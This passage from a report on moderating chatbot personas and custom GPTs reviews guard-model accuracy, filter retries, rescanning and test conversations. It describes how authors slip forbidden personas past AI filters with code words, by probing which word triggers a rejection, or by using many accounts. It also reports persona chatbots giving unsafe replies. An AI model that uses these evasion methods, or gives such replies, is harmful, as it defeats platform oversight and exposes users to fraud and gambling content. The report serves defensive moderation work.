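For the four language models, the average miss rate ranged from 63.6% to 68.1%, depending on the kind of rewriting. These figures combine the effects of implicit wording and rewriting, because the comments were already implicit when Kang and colleagues rewrote them. Rewriting alone added little. Across all seven filters, the miss rate rose by 10 points, and implicit wording accounted for almost 9 of them. (The model wrote new comments at the implicit stage, so the comparison isn't between two versions of the same comments.)

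The filters also missed more than half of the comments before the extra training, and between 52% and 60% of the toxic posts in five public collections. The two commercial services did worst on the final comments, each missing about 91%.

Larger models were not consistently better. Among the Qwen3 models, the 8-billion-parameter version missed 47% of the rewritten comments, the 14-billion version 65%, and the 32-billion version 51%. After training on the generated comments, Qwen3-8B had an average accuracy of 92.0% on the public collections, slightly higher than the 90.8% it reached after training on a mixture of public data.

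Missing context may explain some of the failures. The filters received only the comment, while the people who rated its harmfulness also saw the discussion it replied to. Sarcasm can look like praise to a reader who doesn't know what it refers to. Comments that began as sarcastic posts were among the hardest to catch. GPT-5.4 missed 85% of them after rewriting, compared with 53% of those that began as direct attacks.

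### Guards that reason about a written policy

Guards such as Llama Guard learn a fixed set of forbidden categories during training. Newer guards receive a written policy along with the text, so a platform can change its rules without retraining the model. The platform could also note in the policy that some users write "aquarium" for "casino". Many of these guards can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

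In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a guard of this kind. Its three settings let it reason about every rule in the policy, none of them, or only those it predicts will be hard to apply. They compared it with other guards on six sets of safety tests, none designed to test coded vocabulary. The table shows average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard | Reasoning | F1 score | Seconds per text | Tokens written |
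|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | None | 74.6 | 0.8 | 3 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | Off | 83.3 | 2.3 | 58 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | On | 83.9 | 6.7 | 151 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | Low | 90.5 | 8.1 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | High | 82.0 | 63.0 | 1,600 |
| AdaGuard, 4 billion | Off | 89.3 | 2.6 | 116 |
| AdaGuard, 4 billion | On | 89.7 | 11.6 | 1,069 |
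| AdaGuard, 4 billion | Difficult rules only | 90.3 | 7.5 | 669 |

AdaGuard took more than four times as long when it reasoned about everything, and its score rose by less than half a point. The gpt-oss-safeguard model was slowest and least accurate at its highest reasoning setting.

Before the last stage of training, reasoning raised AdaGuard's score on hard cases by 7 to 9 points and made little difference on easy ones. Late in training, when AdaGuard chose to reason, the reasoning corrected about 23% of its verdicts and changed about 17% from correct to wrong.

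Kazemi Rad and colleagues estimated the difficulty of a case from how often the verdicts of three models agreed. By that measure, a coded persona may look easy. If none of the models recognizes the code, all three will classify a persona who loves the aquarium as harmless. A guard trained on these difficulty labels would probably skip reasoning about such a persona, though reasoning might not have helped.

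At AdaGuard's slowest setting, a check takes about twelve seconds. An author could tolerate that wait when saving a persona, but a visitor would notice it before every reply. A machine checking one text at a time would get through 10,000 new personas in about 32 hours. If each persona then received 100 messages, checking those too would take more than four months.

### What the persona leaves out

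The word "aquarium" can make a chatbot talk about roulette only if the model learned that second meaning in training or can infer it from the definition, for example from mentions of chips and a dealer. A filter that uses the same model has learned the same meaning, and a filter that reads the definition has the same clues. In both cases, a more capable filter can close much of the gap between what the chatbot understands and what the filter catches.

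The filter needs to read all the fields together, though. If the platform checks each field separately, the name "Aquarium Guide" passes because it contains no clue, and the chips and the dealer may pass as details of an ordinary story. The chatbot receives the fields as one text, so it can connect them.

A visitor who knows the code can also explain it to the chatbot in the first message, after the author has saved the persona. Only a check on the conversation can catch this. Some code words don't need to reach the chatbot. They may be in a name or tagline to attract people who already know the code and can steer the conversation toward gambling themselves.

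Short personas make this harder, and a Character.AI persona could consist of just a name and a greeting. Suppose 1,000 authors each save a persona called "Aquarium Guide" with the greeting "Welcome! Shall we look around?", and only a few of them use "aquarium" to mean a casino. The texts are identical, so a filter that checks only the text has to treat them all the same, however capable its model is. To tell them apart, the platform needs other information, such as the author's earlier violations or what the chatbot says to visitors.

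## What can be caught after the text has been saved?

A save-time check gives an author as many chances as the platform allows. Suppose a filter catches each version of a forbidden persona 95% of the time, and the author rewrites the persona after every rejection. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The version that passes then shapes every later conversation. But the platform has a copy of the text too. It can check the persona again whenever its filter improves, and it can judge the chatbot by its replies.

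### How much retrying helps

The 64% depends on the attempts being independent. A filter could also reach 95% by catching every version from 95 authors in 100 and no version from the other five, who might use a code word it can't detect. Then 5% of authors would get through whether they tried once or 20 times. Authors who learn from each rejection can do better than 64%. Someone who changes one word at a time may soon find out which word triggers the filter, and then has to disguise only that one.

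If attempts are independent, limiting retries can help as much as a far better filter. The table shows the chance that at least one version gets through.

| Attempts | Filter catches 95% | Filter catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

An author is less likely to get past the weaker filter in three attempts than past the stronger one in 20. But the limit applies to each account, so an author with seven accounts gets 21 attempts. Honest authors also need retries, because filters flag harmless text. OpenAI, for example, lets a builder edit a GPT and try again after a denied appeal.

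A log of rejected versions makes it riskier for authors to retry with a code word. Suppose an author submits a persona about a casino, gets a rejection, and then saves the same text with "aquarium" in place of "casino". A filter that checks only the second version may find nothing wrong, but a program that compares the two versions will find the changed word and can show moderators the new code word.

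An honest author can also save a near-copy of a rejected persona. If a filter rejects Old Marten because of his nine-year-old grandson, for example, the author may make the grandson an adult and save again. A near-copy therefore justifies a closer look, but not automatic rejection.

### Checking old text with a better filter

Saved personas remain on the platform's servers, so the platform can apply an improved filter to all of them. An email filter, by contrast, usually has to classify a message before the recipient reads it.

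Rescanning saved text reduces the advantage of a new code word. If moderators discover only after eight weeks that "aquarium" means "casino", the personas that gamblers saved in those weeks still contain the word unless the gamblers have edited it out, and a rescan can find them all at once. The rescan will also flag personas about keeping fish, so the platform needs a guard model or a person to tell them apart.

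Rescanning also catches simple oversights. On Character.AI, one rescan of all descriptions for the word "pedophile" would have found the character that Kieserman and colleagues reported to the company.

Rescanning saved personas takes modest computing power. One machine could rescan 750,000 of them in a week at 0.8 seconds per text, the speed of the fastest guard model in the AdaGuard comparison.

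Platforms need to rescan saved text after builders edit it, even if the filter hasn't changed. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs*, builders can still edit their GPTs if they meet the plan and permission requirements. Platforms can also rescan text when they move it to a new product. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says the company plans to help builders turn their GPTs into plugins, which would be a convenient time to check old instructions.

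### What a repeated scan found in the GPT Store

In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues scanned the GPT Store from the outside. Every two weeks from March 26 to October 23, 2024, their software entered 10,000 common English words into the store's search box and recorded the results. It collected 755,297 GPTs in 16 rounds.

The language model GPT-4o mini then read each GPT's name, description and conversation starters (opening questions the builder suggests to visitors). It gave each GPT a risk score from 0 to 1 for each of 11 forbidden uses, such as fraud and hate speech. Two of the researchers checked the 3,166 GPTs that scored at least 0.70 and counted a GPT as misused only if both agreed. This left 2,051 misused GPTs from 1,634 builders. The largest groups involved illegal activity (710), fraud (544, including plagiarism) and economic harm such as gambling (338).

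The researchers chose the 0.70 threshold because it gave the best F1 score on 459 GPTs that they had labeled by hand. The formula, with P for precision and R for recall, is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision was 0.741 and recall 0.831, so F1 was about 0.78. A comparison method measured how closely the embedding of each GPT's text matched descriptions of the forbidden uses. At its best setting, it flagged essentially every GPT in the test and still had an F1 of 0.67, because about half of the test GPTs broke the rules. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common violations were in the test. Embeddings did badly partly because they barely distinguish a GPT that detects fake news from one that writes it.

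The language model made some of the same mistakes. Shen and colleagues examined 120 GPTs that the model had flagged but the reviewers had cleared. Of these, 26 were designed to prevent misuse, for example by detecting scams, and 22 were games or fictional characters. Games and characters would probably cause many more false alarms on a persona platform, where most of the text is fiction.

On September 11, 2024, the researchers sent OpenAI a list of the 1,804 misused GPTs they had found so far. By September 25, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest removal in the eight months of data. Many had been in the store for months. The researchers had identified them from public text, so OpenAI could probably have found most of them earlier by scanning the same text.

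Five builders made new misused GPTs after OpenAI removed their earlier ones. One builder's GPT, which had the word "JAILBROKEN" in its name, disappeared around July 31. On August 3 the builder created another with the same name minus that word. The true number of returning builders is probably higher than five, because the study counted anyone who came back with a new account as a different person and ended only about a month after the large removal in September.

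### What the public text leaves out

Shen and colleagues judged each GPT by how its builder advertised it, because the store returns the instructions field empty to everyone except the builder. A GPT called "Aquarium Guide" with a harmless description and forbidden instructions would therefore have passed.

To find some of the GPTs with hidden purposes, researchers checked the web domains linked to GPTs and their builders against VirusTotal, which combines verdicts from more than 90 security companies. They found 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs, many of which were presented as ordinary services such as trading platforms. Three builders linked to a harmless domain that redirected visitors to a malicious one. A platform therefore needs to follow links to their destination and repeat the check later, because the destination can change without any edit to the saved text.

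The share of misused GPTs, 2,051 out of 755,297 (0.27%), is a lower bound because it leaves out hidden instructions and every GPT on which the two reviewers disagreed. The researchers also checked 120 random GPTs that the software had not flagged and found no violations, but that sample is too small to rule out thousands more misused GPTs. If 1% of the unflagged GPTs broke the rules, there would be about 7,500 more, and a sample of 120 would still contain none about 30% of the time.

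### How many flags people would have to review

Suppose the true rate of misuse was 0.27%, and OpenAI had run a filter with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate over the whole collection.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misused GPTs | 2,051 | 1,948 |
| Other GPTs | 753,246 | 15,065 |
| Total | 755,297 | 17,013 |

Only about 11% of the flags would be true violations. Reviewing every flag at five minutes each would take one person about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks.

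If violations were five times as common, the filter would flag about 24,600 GPTs and 40% of the flags would be correct. Reviewers would have more flags to check but would spend a smaller share of their time on false ones.

A second automatic check can shorten the queue. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true violations and 10% of the false alarms, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's. Reviewers would then have about 3,260 cases instead of 17,013, and more than half would be real violations. However, the second check would wrongly dismiss 195 violations that the first filter caught. Its mistakes are more likely to be unrelated to the first filter's if it uses different evidence, such as the chatbot's replies.

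### Judging a chatbot by its replies

A test conversation can expose a persona whose text the filter can't decode, even if the tester never reads the instructions. If the instructions use "aquarium" for "casino" and the chatbot interprets the word as intended, its replies may mention roulette in plain words.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, automated such tests for GPTs. They searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework", which relate to OpenAI's rules on romantic companionship, privacy and academic dishonesty. For each GPT they found, they used GPT-4o to write five direct requests, based on the GPT's name and description, that might lead to a violation. Their software sent these requests to the GPT and used GPT-4o to check the answers against a more detailed version of OpenAI's rules. They classed a GPT as breaking the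 rules if at least one of its answers did.

In a small test of 40 answers, the judge agreed closely with a single human annotator. Its F1 score was 0.975, which corresponds to about one mistake. The researchers had first tried indirect requests as well, such as asking how a character in a story would commit fraud. But the three people who labeled those answers agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance, so the main study used only direct requests.

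Of the 782 GPTs tested, 459 (58.7%) gave at least one answer that broke the rules. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. These rates don't apply to the whole store, because the researchers searched for subjects where violations were likely.

Most of the violations did not depend on the saved text. When Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to the ordinary GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, the ordinary model and the custom GPT received the same verdict for about 93% of the 688 GPTs they could compare. In the GPT-4 comparison, 382 custom GPTs had broken the rules, and the ordinary model also broke them in 348 of those cases. One GPT advertised for searching and summarizing documents wrote a complete university essay on request, but its builder may have done nothing to encourage this.

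To judge the persona, a platform therefore needs to ask the original model the same questions. Shen and colleagues recommend this comparison because a GPT that misbehaves more than the original model may have been designed to do so. The remaining 34 GPTs in the comparison with GPT-4 would be the first to investigate. Fixing the other 348 would mean changing the model.

A GPT can also advertise a forbidden service and fail to deliver it, but a text filter would treat it the same as one that delivers. Shen and colleagues sent the builders' own conversation starters to 1,314 misused GPTs. Those that used no outside tools answered between 46% of the questions, for hate speech, and 94%, for government decisions.

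### Test conversations on persona platforms

Wei and colleagues found a much larger difference between personas and ordinary models. They chose 100 popular characters and 100 others at random on each of 16 persona platforms, and asked each character 50 questions from a set of 5,000. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The unsafe share ranged from just under 39% on LoveScape to about 80% on Joyland.

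The researchers picked the harder questions from an existing safety test, so a visitor would not encounter these rates in ordinary chats. The model that graded the answers agreed with human reviewers on 85% of a sample of 500, but its errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 47 percentage points. Popular characters gave more unsafe answers than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight.

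Part of the gap probably comes from the platforms' models, which companies often adjust for role-play and less restricted conversation. But the saved text seems to matter too, because on every platform the characters differed from each other by more than chance would explain.

The results also suggest that run-time checks seldom intervened. Wei and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if the character declined to answer or the platform blocked or withdrew the answer. Refusals made up a smaller share of safe answers on the persona platforms than among the general-purpose models, except on JanitorAI, where they made up 28%.

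Tests that ask single questions miss harm that develops over a conversation. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a language model plays a user who talks to the character for several turns, and the worst reply decides the verdict, so a later safe reply can't cancel an earlier unsafe one. Such tests need many more messages. Rodriguez and colleagues needed five messages per GPT, while *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used nine simulated users and 25 scenarios on Character.AI and collected 1,586 exchanges to test two characters.

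Longer tests can still miss a coded persona if the simulated user never raises the forbidden subject. A tester who asks "Aquarium Guide" about fish may get only harmless answers. Testers can ask every persona about subjects on the platform's forbidden list, such as gambling, whatever the persona's description says.

### Choosing which personas to test

A platform with millions of personas can start by checking those most likely to give unsafe answers. Wei and colleagues trained several simple classifiers to predict this risk from a character's popularity, whether it was allowed to produce adult content, and features such as its occupation, personality and relationship to the user. A language model extracted most of these from the character's name, tags, description and opening scene. Villains, criminals and cruel characters tended to give more unsafe answers, while humble and diplomatic ones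 tended to give fewer.

The best classifier identified less safe characters with an F1 score of 0.81. But the researchers labeled a character "unsafer" only if its rate of unsafe answers was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and "safer" only if its rate was below the mean. They left out the characters in between, which would be about a third of the total if the rates followed a bell curve. A real platform would also have to classify those characters, which are the hardest to get right.

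Predictions for specific kinds of harm were less accurate. The best F1 score was 0.75 for security threats and 0.56 for defamation. Predictions also depend on an honest description, so an author who presents a villain as a humble librarian would make the character look safer than it is. Wei and colleagues suggest using the predictions to warn visitors and to advise authors while they write, which does less damage than removing a character when the prediction is wrong.

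Reviewers can also check the most popular GPTs first. The 2,051 misused GPTs averaged 361 conversations each, or about 740,000 in total. One GPT, which rewrote AI-generated text to get it past detectors, accounted for about 300,000 of those conversations.

### What an author's history can add

Shen and colleagues recommend a reputation system that tracks builders who repeatedly break the rules. Of the 1,634 builders of misused GPTs in their data, 1,509 had made only one, so an earlier published violation could not have identified them. The other 125 had made 542 between them. If OpenAI had banned each builder after the first violation, it would have prevented at most 417 misused GPTs, or 20% of the total.

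A platform's own records could identify more misused GPTs, because they include rejected attempts that outsiders can't see. How quickly a builder creates GPTs is another clue. One builder made 97 misused GPTs in four hours, which an hourly limit on new GPTs would have stopped early. Linking a real identity is not much of a safeguard, since about 7.8% of the builders of misused GPTs had linked a LinkedIn account, compared with 5.5% of other builders.

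The more personas an honest author saves, the more likely it also becomes that one will be flagged by mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless personas, an author who saves 50 has a 64% chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. A reputation system should therefore count only violations that a reviewer has confirmed, because counting every flag would penalize the most productive authors.

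### What user reports miss

People who seek out a forbidden persona have little reason to report it, and nobody else can report a private one. Of the misused GPTs, 68% had no user reviews, which suggests that few visitors leave any feedback.

Even a good report may have little effect. When Rodriguez and colleagues sent OpenAI their evidence, the company directed them to a public form that required a separate report for each GPT, which they considered unfeasible for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs were gone. OpenAI removed far more of the GPTs reported by Shen and colleagues, perhaps because the GPTs' names and descriptions already showed the violation. A GPT is a less obvious case for removal if it breaks a rule only when someone asks it to, as the plain model also does.

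### Costs and privacy

| Measure | What it catches best | Main cost | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescanning | Old personas with newly discovered disguises or code words | One check per persona, plus review of false alarms | Rereads saved text, including private personas |
| Run-time checks | Harm that emerges in real conversations | A check on every message | Processes everything visitors write |
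| Test conversations | Harmful replies, however the author disguised the instructions | From a few messages to hundreds per persona | Needs no real user's chats |
| Account history | Repeated attempts and mass production | Little computing, but reviewers must confirm violations | Links an author's saved texts over time |
| User reports | Harm that visitors notice and object to | Staff to read the reports | May show reviewers parts of a private chat |

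Test conversations cost much less than human review. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing the requests and judging the answers for all 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each. They estimate that a five-minute human review costs about $1.25 in wages. At those prices, testing all 755,297 GPTs would cost about $9,700, compared with $940,000 for human review. The $9,700 excludes the cost of generating the GPTs' own answers, which the researchers obtained through an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

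Outsiders can't test at that scale. Shen and colleagues were limited to 40 messages every three hours, and at that rate one account would need more than six years to send each GPT a single message. The platform can set its own limits and read the instructions, so it is in a much better position to run these tests.

Only run-time checks can catch a visitor who explains the code to the chatbot, but they are also the most intrusive measure, since people tell chatbots things they would not put in a public profile. To reduce the intrusion, the platform could score each reply, discard the messages and record only how often each persona's replies trigger the filter. If the average persona triggers it in 5 replies per 1,000 and "Aquarium Guide" triggers it in 60, moderators have a reason to read its definition and run test conversations.

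Chats that a company keeps can end up with someone else. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the bankrupt company scheduled an auction for December 1, 2026, which included the chats of 2.1 million minors.
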